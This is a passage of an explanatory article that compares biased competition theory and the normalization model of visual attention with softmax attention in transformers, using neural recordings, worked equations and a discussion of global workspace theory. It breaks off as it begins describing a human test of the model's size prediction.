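# Biased competition, divisive normalization and softmax attention

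## What do "attention" and "global workspace" mean in brains and in transformers?

In neuroscience, attention is the selection of some of the information reaching the brain for fuller processing, at the expense of the rest. In machine learning, it is an operation in which a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models, assigns weights to its inputs and takes their weighted average. The mathematics of the two looks similar. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, accounted for the effects of attention on visual neurons with a model that divides each neuron's input by the pooled activity of many neurons plus a constant. Transformers use softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

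Both formulas divide by a sum, but how much further does the mathematical likeness go? If the match is close, does it make a transformer any more like a global workspace? According to a prominent theory of consciousness, the global workspace is a limited-capacity store from which the brain broadcasts selected information to all its specialised parts. Transformers may resemble the brain in this way, or they may share with it only a form of gain control, which adjusts neurons' sensitivity to keep their responses in a useful range and operates from the earliest stages of visual cortex.

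### One neuron, two stimuli

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A neuron in visual cortex responds only to certain features, such as a range of colours or orientations, in a small region of the visual field. That region and those features make up its receptive field. In V4, an intermediate area of visual cortex, receptive fields are large enough to hold two objects at once, so experimenters can measure how a single neuron responds to both.

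Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, flashed small coloured bars inside the receptive fields of V4 neurons while a monkey kept its eyes on a central spot. One cell fired at 11.75 spikes per second to a vertical green bar and at 4.51 to a vertical yellow one. Together, the two bars produced 5.31 spikes per second, less than half the response to the green bar alone and well below the 16 or so expected if the cell simply added its inputs. Pairing the vertical green bar with a tilted green bar, which produced 17.80 on its own, raised the response to 13.81.

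In both cases the response to the pair fell between the responses to its members. Across all sixteen companion bars, a weighted average described this cell fairly well:

response to pair ≈ w × (response to second bar) + (1 − w) × (response to first bar)

Here w was 0.67, so the second bar counted for about twice as much as the first. The monkey had no reason to attend to either bar in this experiment. In a second experiment, it had to watch one bar of the pair for a target, and the cell's response moved towards the rate that bar evoked alone. According to Robert Desimone and John Duncan's 1995 theory of biased competition, such results reflect competition between stimuli, which attention biases in favour of the attended one.

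A neuron's response also depends on contrast, which is how much a stimulus differs in brightness from its background. A neuron does not respond below some threshold contrast. Above it, the firing rate rises with contrast and then levels off, or saturates. *Attentional Modulation of Visual Processing* (Reynolds and Chelazzi, 2004) reproduces recordings from a cell in cat visual cortex that levelled off at about 130 spikes per second for a grating at its preferred orientation, but at 84 for a grating at a less preferred one. Because the cell could fire faster than 84 spikes per second, the lower plateau cannot be its maximum rate, and something else must be limiting the response.

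Gain is the strength of a neuron's response to a given input, and attention can change it. Reynolds and Chelazzi illustrate this with a V4 neuron tested at contrasts of 5%, 10% and 80%. When the monkey attended elsewhere, the neuron did not respond to the two fainter stimuli, and its response to the strongest was saturated. When the monkey attended to the stimulus, the neuron responded clearly at 10% contrast, peaking at about 35 spikes per second, but its responses at 5% and 80% did not change. Attention acted roughly like an increase in contrast, an effect neuroscientists call a change in contrast gain. In other experiments, attention scales up the whole response, even at high contrast, and they call that a change in response gain.

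### Softmax attention, step by step

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that it updates layer by layer. Most components of a layer process each position separately. *Transformers (II)*, a set of university course slides by O'Connor (2025), explains that attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another. In the slides' example sentence, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a useful vector for "it" has to draw on the vectors for earlier words, especially "chicken" and "road".

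Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the version of attention it uses. The network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices of numbers learned in training, which gives three new vectors:

- The query represents the position as the one now under update.
- The key represents the position as a possible source of information for others.
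- The value is the content that the position passes on.

To update a position, the network takes the dot product of its query with each key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). It divides each dot product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The result is the score, or logit, sᵢ of token i. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

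wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Finally the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text has only three tokens, "chicken", "road" and "it". The network is updating "it", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 1). Each key has four entries, so √dₖ is 2.

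| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| road | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| it | (1, 0, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), or about (0.755, 0.335). Most of it comes from "chicken", but every token contributes because an exponential is never zero.

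The weights depend on one another. If the score of "road" rises from 1 to 2, the weight of "chicken" falls from 0.665 to 0.468, even though the score of "chicken" stays the same. The yellow bar example showed a similar dependence, which is why people compare the two systems.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With keys of 64 entries, as in the original model, the dot products would have a standard deviation of 8, and differences of that size put nearly all the weight on one token. The gradients, which training uses to adjust the network, then become extremely small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did worse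 when keys were long.

Each attention layer in a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original model had eight heads per attention layer. It joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix to return to the original vector size of 512. It used six layers to read the input and six more to produce the output. Later models are much deeper, and the largest version of GPT-3 had 96 layers. When a model generates text, it must not use tokens to the right of the current one, so the network sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. After each step, the layer adds its result to the position's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

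*Machine Learning* (2025) still describes scaled dot-product attention as powerful and widely used. Every position in every head has its own query and its own set of weights, so an eight-head layer processing 100 tokens computes 800 sets of weights at once. Softmax makes tokens compete within each set, but the formula itself doesn't select a single winner for the whole layer.

### The global workspace

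Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, tries to explain why some of the information in a brain becomes conscious while most does not. Its supporters use "conscious" primarily to mean that a person can report the information, remember it and act on it. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues call this conscious access in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020). They distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, the pure subjective experience, but note that the importance of the distinction is hotly disputed.

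According to Baars's theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for recognising faces or judging positions in space, that run unconsciously and in parallel. Their outputs compete to enter a shared workspace that holds very little at a time. The workspace broadcasts whatever enters it to all the other processes, including those for memory, language and action. The theory identifies this broadcast with conscious access. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene gives the example of a driver who notices the low-fuel light. The driver can then mention the light, worry about it or look for a petrol station, whereas in the car the same information goes to the warning lamp and very little else.

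Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their collaborators began turning this psychological theory into a neural one in 1998. Their workspace is a population of neurons with long-range connections, spread over several brain regions and especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. Information enters it by ignition, which Mashour and colleagues define as the sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of some workspace neurons while inhibition silences the rest. Signals then travel back down to the processors that supplied the content, forming a loop that sustains the activity. Without ignition, activity stays local and fades, according to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*.

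A good deal of evidence supports such a transition. Mashour and colleagues review experiments in which the same stimulus is sometimes seen and sometimes missed. Brain activity on seen and missed trials can be alike for the first 200 milliseconds and then diverge abruptly, at around 200 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers still argue over which later brain signals mark conscious access itself and which mark what follows it, such as preparing a report.

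The limit on capacity shows up in the attentional blink, in which people often fail to see a second target that appears briefly while the first is igniting the workspace.

Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, describes attention as a pyramid of selection processes, of which only the last controls entry to the workspace. Attention can also act on information that never becomes conscious. On this view, attention is necessary for conscious access but not sufficient. Victor Lamme and Ned Block, among others, doubt that it is necessary. They suggest that people may already experience strong but unattended stimuli without reporting them. If Dehaene is right, finding attention-like selection in a system is not enough to establish whether the system has a workspace, and one would also need to know where in the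 pyramid that selection occurs.

Researchers use the word "workspace" in more than one way when describing transformers. Some mean a component that an engineer adds. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai to link separately trained vision and language networks through a shared workspace, and a more recent system that builds an explicit workspace into existing language models. Others apply the word to the ordinary transformer. *The Ignition Index* (2026) treats the residual stream as a shared communication channel and the attention heads as the routing system. An obvious objection to this second usage is that a transformer seems to have no bottleneck that its contents must compete for. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats this as a serious objection, but reports new experiments that found limited capacity, broadcast and ignition-like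 transitions within a single pass through a model, and considers these findings a partial answer.

### Three senses of "precursor"

It is tempting to call the brain models precursors of softmax attention, but the word can mean at least three things.

It can mean only that the neuroscience models came earlier, which is true but implies little. Biased competition dates from 1995, the normalization model of attention from 2009 and the transformer from 2017.

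It can mean that the formulas are mathematically equivalent, so renaming symbols or making a substitution turns one into the other. We can determine this by algebra alone, regardless of what the inventors of either formula had read.

It can also mean that the later designers took the idea from the earlier work, either directly or through people they learned from. The evidence for this is papers, citations and testimony. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for computer vision, are a fairly clear case. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, link their layered structure and use of convolution to what was known about the primate visual system. They also call the normalization steps in artificial networks "similar to" normalization in neural circuits, but this similarity doesn't imply that one came from the other.

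Two fields may arrive at the same formula independently, especially one as simple as dividing each item by a total, so equivalence does not prove descent. An idea's formula may also change as the idea passes from one field to another.

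## What does biased competition theory say, and what did the recordings show?

Biased competition began as a theory in words, with no equation. *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) drew on similar models from 1973 and 1984 and started from two facts about human vision, which are that its capacity is limited and that people can filter out what they don't need. Both facts show up in a typical experiment, where people see a brief flash of black and white letters and try to report only the black ones. Adding more black letters makes people much less likely to report any given black letter, while adding more white letters makes almost no difference.

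The limit seems to lie in perceiving the objects, and much less in remembering or responding to them. Two objects interfere with each other when they appear together, but not when they appear about a second apart, even though the person must still remember both answers and give them together at the end.

### Receptive fields as the scarce resource

Desimone and Duncan traced part of this limit to receptive fields. Information about an object's identity passes along the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V4 to areas TEO and TE in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Receptive fields get larger along the way. Near the centre of gaze, they are typically about 0.2 degrees across in V1, 3 in V4, 6 in TEO and 25 in TE. For comparison, a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.

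A large receptive field may help the brain recognise an object wherever it appears, but also creates ambiguity. Suppose a colour-sensitive IT neuron adds up light over its whole field. One might not be able to tell from its firing rate alone whether the field contains one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. The more objects there are in the field, the less one can infer about any of them from the neuron's response. Objects therefore compete for the response, in that one gains influence over it at the expense of the rest.

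In the theory, objects also compete outside the ventral stream. Neurons that represent location also have large receptive fields, and the eyes can move to only one target at a time. Desimone and Duncan concluded that objects compete at several points between the eye and the muscles.

### What tips the competition

Some biases are bottom-up, meaning they come from the stimulus. An object has an advantage if it differs from everything around it, appears suddenly or is bright, large or unfamiliar. Because what matters depends on the task, there must also be top-down bias, which favours whatever the person currently needs. Desimone and Duncan proposed that the brain keeps a short-term description of the wanted information, called the attentional template, and that inputs matching it gain an advantage in visual cortex. A template can specify a colour, a shape, a location or a combination of these,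 so attending to a location is only one form of top-down bias.

The template helps explain why some searches are harder than others. After a little practice, people can find a digit among letters about equally fast however many letters there are. When the other items resemble the target, each additional one typically adds about 50 milliseconds to the search. On the standard view, a mental spotlight takes this long to move from one item to the next. Desimone and Duncan pointed out that the added time per item varies continuously from task to task. On their account, an item that resembles the target also partly matches the template, so it takes some of the target's advantage.

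They also cited an experiment in which two targets shown one after the other interfered with each other for several hundred milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with a spotlight that moves every 50 milliseconds. In their theory, attention emerges from many slow competitions that run in parallel across the visual field, rather than from a separate device.

### Recordings from single neurons

If stimuli compete for receptive fields, attention should have the most effect when two stimuli fall within the same receptive field. Moran and Desimone had found this pattern in 1985. Their monkeys judged stimuli at one location and ignored stimuli shown at the same time at another. Instruction trials at the start of each run showed the monkey which location to attend to, and the later displays did not mark it.

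When the target and distractor both lay inside a V4 neuron's receptive field, the target largely determined the response, as if the field had shrunk around it. When one of the two lay outside the field, attention made no difference. Attention also had no effect in V1, where receptive fields were too small to hold both stimuli. The theory grew partly out of these results, so they aren't an independent test of it.

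Other results fitted the theory less well. In 1993 Motter reported effects of attention in V1, V2 and V4 with only one stimulus inside the receptive field and others outside it. Attending to that stimulus was almost as likely to weaken the response as to strengthen it. Desimone and Duncan suggested that Motter's more crowded displays had increased the competition. This is plausible, but it means that stimuli can compete without sharing a receptive field, at least as receptive fields are usually measured.

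Chelazzi and colleagues (1993) studied selection by appearance. For each IT neuron, they chose a "good" picture that excited it strongly and a "poor" one that excited it little or not at all. The monkey saw one of the two as a cue, remembered it through a blank delay, and then had to look at the matching picture when both appeared together. It did not know in advance where the match would be.

The average response of 22 cells was at first strong whichever picture was the target. The firing rate then stayed high if the good picture was the target but fell within 200 milliseconds if the poor one was, even though the good picture was still in the receptive field. The responses diverged about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, early enough to help guide them.

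Desimone's *Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex* (1998) reviews a larger set of 88 neurons from the same task, including trials on which neither picture matched the cue. On those trials, the response to the pair fell between the responses to the two pictures alone. When one picture did match, the response to the pair had moved most or all of the way to the response to that picture alone by the time the eyes moved. Pure amplification of the chosen picture can't explain this, because choosing the poor picture sharply reduced the response to the good one.

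When the pictures appeared on opposite sides of the visual field, the response depended mostly on the picture on the side that the recorded hemisphere mainly represents. Which picture was the target made little difference.

These experiments also showed activity that might be the template. During the blank delay, IT neurons fired faster when the monkey was waiting for their good picture. Luck and colleagues (1997) saw a similar rise in V2 and V4 when a monkey expected a stimulus inside a neuron's receptive field, before anything had appeared there. Desimone suggests that the signal comes mainly from the prefrontal cortex, where neurons keep firing while an animal holds information in mind, but he calls this perhaps the most speculative part of the theory.

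The IT recordings do not completely rule out a spotlight. Desimone and Duncan concede that a spotlight switching very quickly between the pictures could produce what looks like an initial parallel response. Their main argument against a spotlight was that known memory mechanisms in IT cortex could explain the data without one.

Reynolds and colleagues carried out the most direct quantitative test of the theory in 1999, measuring the interaction between stimuli separately from the effect of attention. In their first experiment, on 18 V4 neurons, adding a second bar significantly changed the response for 83 pairs. For 71 of these, the response moved towards the response to the second bar alone.

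In the second experiment, monkeys watched one of four locations for a diamond and ignored diamonds elsewhere. Two locations were inside the receptive field and two were on the other side of the visual field. The analysis covered 346 pairs of bars and 124 neurons. The table gives w, the second bar's weight in the weighted average introduced earlier. When w is 0.5, the two bars have equal influence.

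| Area | Attention outside the receptive field | Attention on the second bar | Attention on the first bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| V4 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

On average, attention increased the attended bar's influence on the response but left the other bar with a quarter to a third of the weight. The effect varied considerably, and for about a quarter of the pairs, the second bar significantly changed the response but attending to the first bar did not.

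### Competition in human visual cortex

Because experimenters can rarely record from single neurons in people, Kastner and colleagues looked for the same effects in 1998 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of the activity of many neurons. *Mechanisms of Visual Attention in the Human Cortex* (Kastner and Ungerleider, 2000) describes the design. Four colourful, complex images appeared at neighbouring locations in the upper right of the visual field, either one after another or all at once. Over time, each location received the same stimulation in both conditions, but the images could compete only when they appeared together. Participants counted letters at the centre of the screen throughout, which kept their attention off the images.

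V1 responded about equally whether or not the images appeared together. In V2 the response was weaker when they appeared together, and in V4 and TEO the reduction was much larger. Moving the images 4 degrees apart eliminated the reduction in V2 and made it smaller in V4, but had no effect on it in TEO. We would expect this pattern if images interact when they share a receptive field.

In another condition, participants attended to the location nearest the centre and counted how often one image appeared there. Attention raised the response whether the images appeared together or separately, but the increase was larger when they appeared together, so attention cancelled part of the suppression. This effect was strongest in V4 and TEO.

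The imaging results extend the monkey findings to people, but are weaker evidence about the mechanism. A neuron that merely saturated would also respond less in total to four images shown at once than to the same four shown in turn. The single-neuron recordings rule out saturation as the explanation in the monkeys, because adding a poor stimulus lowered the firing rate below the level for the good stimulus alone.

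### One winner across many systems

Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, argue that when objects compete in many parts of the brain, the same object tends to win in each. According to their integrated competition hypothesis, an object that becomes dominant in one system gains support in the others, until they all work on the same object. Without this support, one object could win in an area that handles colour while another wins in an area that controls the eyes.

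An existing computer model called SLAM illustrates this. Suppose a display contains a red O on the left and a green X on the right. The model has separate modules for colour, shape and location, and further modules for pairs of features, such as colour with shape. If someone is looking for red, the units for red become dominant in the colour module. They support the unit for "red O" in the colour-and-shape module and the unit for "red, left" in the colour-and-location module. Those units in turn support "O" in the shape module and "left" in the location module, so the red O becomes dominant in every module.

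The hypothesis fits a behavioural finding. People can report two properties of a single object as easily as one, but they find it harder to report one property of each of two objects.

The theory can also explain extinction, a common effect of damage to one side of the brain. A patient with extinction can notice a single object on the side opposite the damage, but misses it if another object appears on the good side at the same time. If a disadvantage in any one system spreads to the rest, damage in many different places should cause extinction, as it does. Monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex on one side tend to look towards the stimulus on that side when stimuli appear on both. Desimone and Duncan cite a study in which a second lesion, in the parietal cortex of the opposite hemisphere, corrected this bias. That result is easier to explain if the first lesion upset a balance than if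 it simply removed an ability.

Integration has exceptions. Duncan and colleagues note that irrelevant sounds on one side can draw visual attention there, while irrelevant sights do not draw auditory attention in the same way. Some patients neglect one side in one sense but not in another.

This part of the theory comes closest to a global workspace, since a single object comes to dominate many specialised systems at once. But the systems reach agreement through their connections with one another, and the hypothesis includes no central store that broadcasts the winner.

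### From a description to an equation

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, object that biased competition, as first presented, is only descriptive. It predicts that attending to one of several stimuli will bring a neuron's response closer to what that stimulus evokes alone, but proposes no specific mechanism. They argue that many studies that call their results "consistent with biased competition" have confirmed little more than this prediction.

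The objection is fair to the 1995 article, which reviews several possible circuits and says that the data were insufficient to choose between them. But other researchers soon built working models. Turova and Rolls (2019), in *Analysis of Biased Competition and Cooperation for Attention in the Cerebral Cortex*, trace these models from an early one of IT cortex by Usher and Niebur to the one Reynolds and colleagues published with their recordings in 1999. The 1999 model uses an equation that Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1973 to show how a network could stay sensitive to weak inputs without saturating on strong ones.

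In the model, each stimulus activates its own population of input neurons. Each population sends both excitation and inhibition to the neuron under study, in proportions that depend on the stimulus. Let E be the total excitation from all the stimuli, I the total inhibition, y the neuron's firing rate and B its maximum rate. The firing rate changes over time according to

dy/dt = (B − y)E − yI − Ay

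Excitation pushes the rate up towards B, and has less effect the closer the rate already is. Inhibition pushes it down towards zero. The constant A makes the activity decay when there is no input. The rate settles where these effects balance, so setting the right-hand side to zero gives the steady response:

y = B·E / (E + I + A)

To model attention, Reynolds and colleagues multiplied both the excitation and the inhibition from the attended stimulus by 5. The next table gives an invented example with their settings of B = 1 and A = 0.2. The preferred stimulus sends 0.8 units of excitation and 0.2 of inhibition, and the poor stimulus sends 0.2 units of excitation and 0.8 of inhibition.

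| Stimuli and attention | E | I | Response y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred alone, unattended | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Poor alone, unattended | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Both, attention elsewhere | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Both, attention on preferred | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| Both, attention on poor | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.29 |

If we ignore A, the response as a fraction of B is excitation's share of the total input. That share is 80% for the preferred stimulus and 20% for the poor one. Showing both stimuli pools their inputs, so the share for the pair must fall between these values. Attending to one stimulus strengthens both its excitation and its inhibition. Most of the poor stimulus's input is inhibition, so attending to it lowers the response to the pair.

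The constant A makes the response to a pair slightly larger than the rule predicts, because A matters less as the total input grows. Two copies of the preferred stimulus would produce a response of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for one. The V4 recordings showed an increase of this kind, equal to about 8% of the maximum response, but the V2 recordings did not.

The equation also explains how the stimulus that evokes the weaker response alone can have more influence on the response to a pair. In the V4 cell described earlier, the second bar had about twice the influence of the first, although the first evoked the stronger response in 13 of the 16 pairings. In the model, a stimulus's influence depends on the total input it sends, while the response it evokes alone depends mainly on the balance of excitation and inhibition.

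In a simulation of 100 neurons with random connection strengths, attention to the second stimulus raised its weight from 0.52 to 0.78, and attention to the first lowered that weight to 0.18. These shifts are larger than the averages for all the recorded pairs, but similar to those for V4 pairs that attention significantly affected, where the weight rose to 0.83 and fell to 0.21. Reynolds and colleagues had chosen the parameters to fit these data, so the agreement mainly shows that the mechanism could work. The model's prediction for a single attended stimulus is a better test. With the same parameters, attention increased the response by an average of 17.5%, within the range that earlier experiments had found.

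Multiplying by 5 doesn't explain where the bias comes from or how strong it must be. Turova and Rolls study the required strength in a different model, which has two levels of neurons joined by forward and feedback connections. A bias applied at the upper level can help the weaker of two stimuli catch up with the stronger one at the lower level, but only once the bias reaches a critical value, which depends linearly on the other inputs. Their analysis suggests that feedback connections can't be very much weaker than forward ones for this to work.

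Lee and Maunsell note that the 1999 model already contains a form of divisive normalization, since it divides by the sum of the inputs. They object that it treats attention as equivalent to an increase in contrast. At high contrast, E and I become so large that A hardly matters, and the response reaches a plateau at B·E/(E + I). Multiplying both E and I by 5 doesn't change that plateau. For a single stimulus, the model therefore produces contrast gain but cannot raise the plateau, even though attention does so in many experiments.

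They also object that the model cannot explain a correlation they found in area MT, which processes motion. Neurons there that showed little normalization when attention was elsewhere also showed little effect of attention. This objection seems less decisive, because Reynolds and colleagues had themselves reported that the effect of attention on the response to a pair of stimuli depended on how strongly the two interacted without attention.

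## How does the normalization model of attention work, and how well does it fit neurons?

The normalization model began as an account of V1, with no role for attention. Heeger and others developed it in the early 1990s to explain why V1 neurons level off at high contrast and why one stimulus can suppress the response to another. In its general form, neuron j responds at the rate

Rⱼ = γ · Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

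- Dⱼ is the neuron's drive, the input it gets from the stimulus before normalization. It grows with contrast and with how well the stimulus matches the neuron's preferences.
- The sum runs over the normalization pool, a large group of neurons with varied preferences.
- σ is the semi-saturation constant. It keeps responses small when all the drives are weak, and prevents division by zero.
- n is the exponent. Higher values exaggerate the differences between drives. In V1 it averages about 2.
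- γ sets the overall scale of the response.

Take a single grating of contrast c, and let n be 1. The grating drives the neuron in proportion to w, which is high for a preferred orientation and low for a poor one. The pool contains neurons of every preference, so its total drive depends only on contrast. The equation becomes

R = γwc / (c + σ)

At low contrast, σ makes up most of the divisor and the response rises in proportion to c. At high contrast, σ hardly matters, so c cancels and the response levels off at γw. With σ at 0.2, increasing the contrast from 10% to 100% raises the response from 33% to 83% of its maximum. An exponent of 2 makes the curve steeper, and the same change in contrast raises it from 20% to 96%.

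This accounts for the cat neuron described earlier, which levelled off at about 130 spikes per second for its preferred grating and at 84 for another. If w is 1 for the first grating and 0.65 for the second, the plateaus have the right ratio. Its response to the second grating stops at 84 because the pool's activity grows as fast as the neuron's own drive.

Suppression by a second stimulus follows from the same division. With two stimuli, the response is

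R = γ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂) / (c₁ + c₂ + σ)

If w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.2, γ is 1 and both contrasts are 0.5, the first stimulus alone produces a response of 0.71 and the second alone produces 0.14. Together they produce 0.50, less than the first alone, because the second stimulus excites this neuron only slightly but adds as much to the pool as the first. When σ is negligible, the response to the pair is an average of w₁ and w₂, weighted by contrast. Reynolds and colleagues measured this averaging in V4, and their 1999 model has the same form.

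Apart from any role in choosing between stimuli, division keeps neurons' firing rates within range. If two neurons share a pool, dividing both rates by the same number preserves the ratio between them. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution may have co-opted these normalization circuits for attention.

### Adding an attention field

The 2009 model simulates a whole population of neurons, arranged by the location x of their receptive fields and by their preferred orientation θ. It calculates their firing rates in five steps:

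1. The stimulus gives each neuron a drive, D(x,θ). The range of locations and orientations that can excite a neuron is its stimulation field.
2. The model multiplies each drive by the attention field, A(x,θ). This is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that represent whatever the animal is attending to.
3. For each neuron, it averages these multiplied drives over a wide range of locations and orientations, called the suppressive field. The result is the suppressive drive, S(x,θ).
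4. It divides the neuron's multiplied drive by S(x,θ) + σ.
5. It subtracts a threshold, and the neuron fires in proportion to whatever remains above it.

Written as equations, with s for the suppressive field, ∗ for the averaging and ⌊ ⌋ for the threshold, the model is

S(x,θ) = s(x,θ) ∗ [A(x,θ) · D(x,θ)]

R(x,θ) = ⌊A(x,θ) · D(x,θ) / (S(x,θ) + σ)⌋

In the simulations, the suppressive field was four times as wide as the stimulation field. The exponent was 1, although Reynolds and Heeger say that fitting real recordings would require a higher value.

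The attention field can have any shape. When an animal attends to a location, the field peaks there and is the same for all orientations. When it looks for a vertical line anywhere, the field peaks at vertical and is the same for all locations. These two fields correspond to the spatial and feature biases of biased competition theory. The model assumes that the attention field comes from higher cortical areas, but does not explain how those areas determine what to favour.

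Attention multiplies the drive before the division, and much depends on this order. Boynton's earlier model (2005) also combined attention with normalization, but applied the gain after the division. A small example shows the difference. One neuron prefers upward motion and another prefers downward motion. Both motions are present, each neuron has a drive of 1, and σ is 0.2. For simplicity, the pool is the sum of the two drives. Without attention, each neuron responds at 1/2.2, or about 0.45. The animal then attends to downward motion, with a gain of 2.

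| Where the gain applies | "Up" neuron | "Down" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Before division | 1/3.2 = 0.31 | 2/3.2 = 0.63 |
| After division | 0.45 | 0.91 |

When the gain is applied before the division, it also increases the divisor, so the "up" neuron's response falls although nothing has acted on it directly. When the gain is applied after the division, the "up" neuron is unaffected, and a model needs a second gain, below 1, to reduce its response. Boynton's model included one. In the 2009 model, the gain never needs to fall below 1 because the division suppresses responses to unattended stimuli.

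### Contrast gain and response gain from one equation

In some experiments attention acts like an increase in stimulus contrast, and in others it scales up the whole response. Reynolds and Heeger derived both effects from the model by changing only the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field.

Take a small stimulus and a wide attention field first. The field covers the neuron and everything active in its pool, so attention multiplies both the drive and the suppressive drive by the same gain g. Leaving out the overall scale,

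r(c) = gc / (gc + σ) = c / (c + σ/g)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by g gives the second form, which is the original curve with σ replaced by σ/g. This is a pure change in contrast gain, because the neuron reaches half its maximum at a lower contrast and the maximum does not change.

Now take a large stimulus and a narrow attention field. The stimulus extends beyond the neuron's stimulation field and adds a further βc to the divisor, where β is between 0 and 1. Attention multiplies the central part of the stimulus but leaves the surrounding part alone:

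r(c) = gc / (gc + βc + σ)

At very low contrast the response is close to gc/σ, so attention multiplies it by g. At very high contrast the response approaches g/(g + β), which still increases with g. Attention therefore raises the plateau, because it strengthens the centre but not the surround.

The table shows the values of both formulas with σ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, using g = 2 for the attended values and g = 1 for the unattended values.

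| Stimulus and attention field | Contrast | Unattended | Attended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stimulus, wide field | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Small stimulus, wide field | 1 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 9% |
| Large stimulus, narrow field | 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.444 | 56% |
| Large stimulus, narrow field | 1 | 0.588 | 0.741 | 26% |

Attention has a similar effect in both cases at low contrast. At full contrast, the effect has almost disappeared in the first case, but about half of it remains in the second. The second case is still a mixture of contrast gain and response gain, because pure response gain would increase the response by the same percentage at every contrast. In this formula, with g at 2 and β no higher than 1, attention can raise the plateau by at most a third. The full simulation comes closer to pure response gain because the attended spot is only a small part of a much wider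 pool.

Reynolds and Heeger used this result to reconcile two experiments in V4. In one, from 2000, attention had its largest effects at intermediate contrasts and only modest ones at high contrast. In the other, by Williford and Maunsell (2006), attention raised firing rates by about 80% at low contrast and still by about 20% at high contrast. The stimuli were small compared with the receptive fields in the first experiment and filled them in the second, a difference in the direction the model requires.

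The model also needs the attention field to be narrower in the second experiment, but nobody had measured its width. Reynolds and Heeger speculated that those monkeys focused more tightly because they had to move their eyes precisely to the target. They also adjusted the parameters and added some background activity to make the simulated curves resemble the recorded ones, and they say they did not try to fit the data. The simulations therefore show only that one mechanism could produce both results.

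The same reasoning applies when two stimuli share a receptive field. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2002) recorded from MT while varying the contrast c of a stimulus that moved in the neuron's preferred direction. A second stimulus moved the opposite way at a fixed contrast, c₂. If the second stimulus contributes only to the divisor, attending to it changes the response from c/(c + c₂ + σ) to c/(c + gc₂ + σ), which has the same effect as increasing σ. With c₂ and σ both at 0.2 and g at 2, attention raises the contrast that produces half the maximum response from 0.4 to 0.6. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue found mainly this kind of change, a change in contrast gain.

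If both stimuli instead always have the same contrast, the model predicts a response of gc/(gc + c + σ) when the animal attends to the preferred stimulus and c/(c + gc + σ) when it attends to the other one. The divisors are identical, so the first response is g times the second at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger offered this as a prediction. A month later, Lee and Maunsell published recordings from almost exactly this experiment, made for another purpose, and described the effect as a change in response gain.

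The shape of the attention field can also explain why two studies found different effects of attention on tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against orientation or direction of motion. McAdams and Maunsell (1999) found that attention to a location made the curves taller without making them narrower. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004) found that attention to a direction of motion strengthened responses to that direction and weakened responses to the opposite one, which sharpened the curve. In the model, an attention field that treats all directions alike only scales the curve, while a field that peaks at one direction sharpens it.

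### A test of the size prediction in people

The model's most distinctive prediction is that attention's effect should shift from response gain to contrast gain as stimuli shrink and the attention field widens. If attention scaled responses after the division, it would always produce response gain, regardless of size. In *When size matters*, Herrmann, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2010) tested the prediction by measuring how well people judged the tilt of a striped patch.

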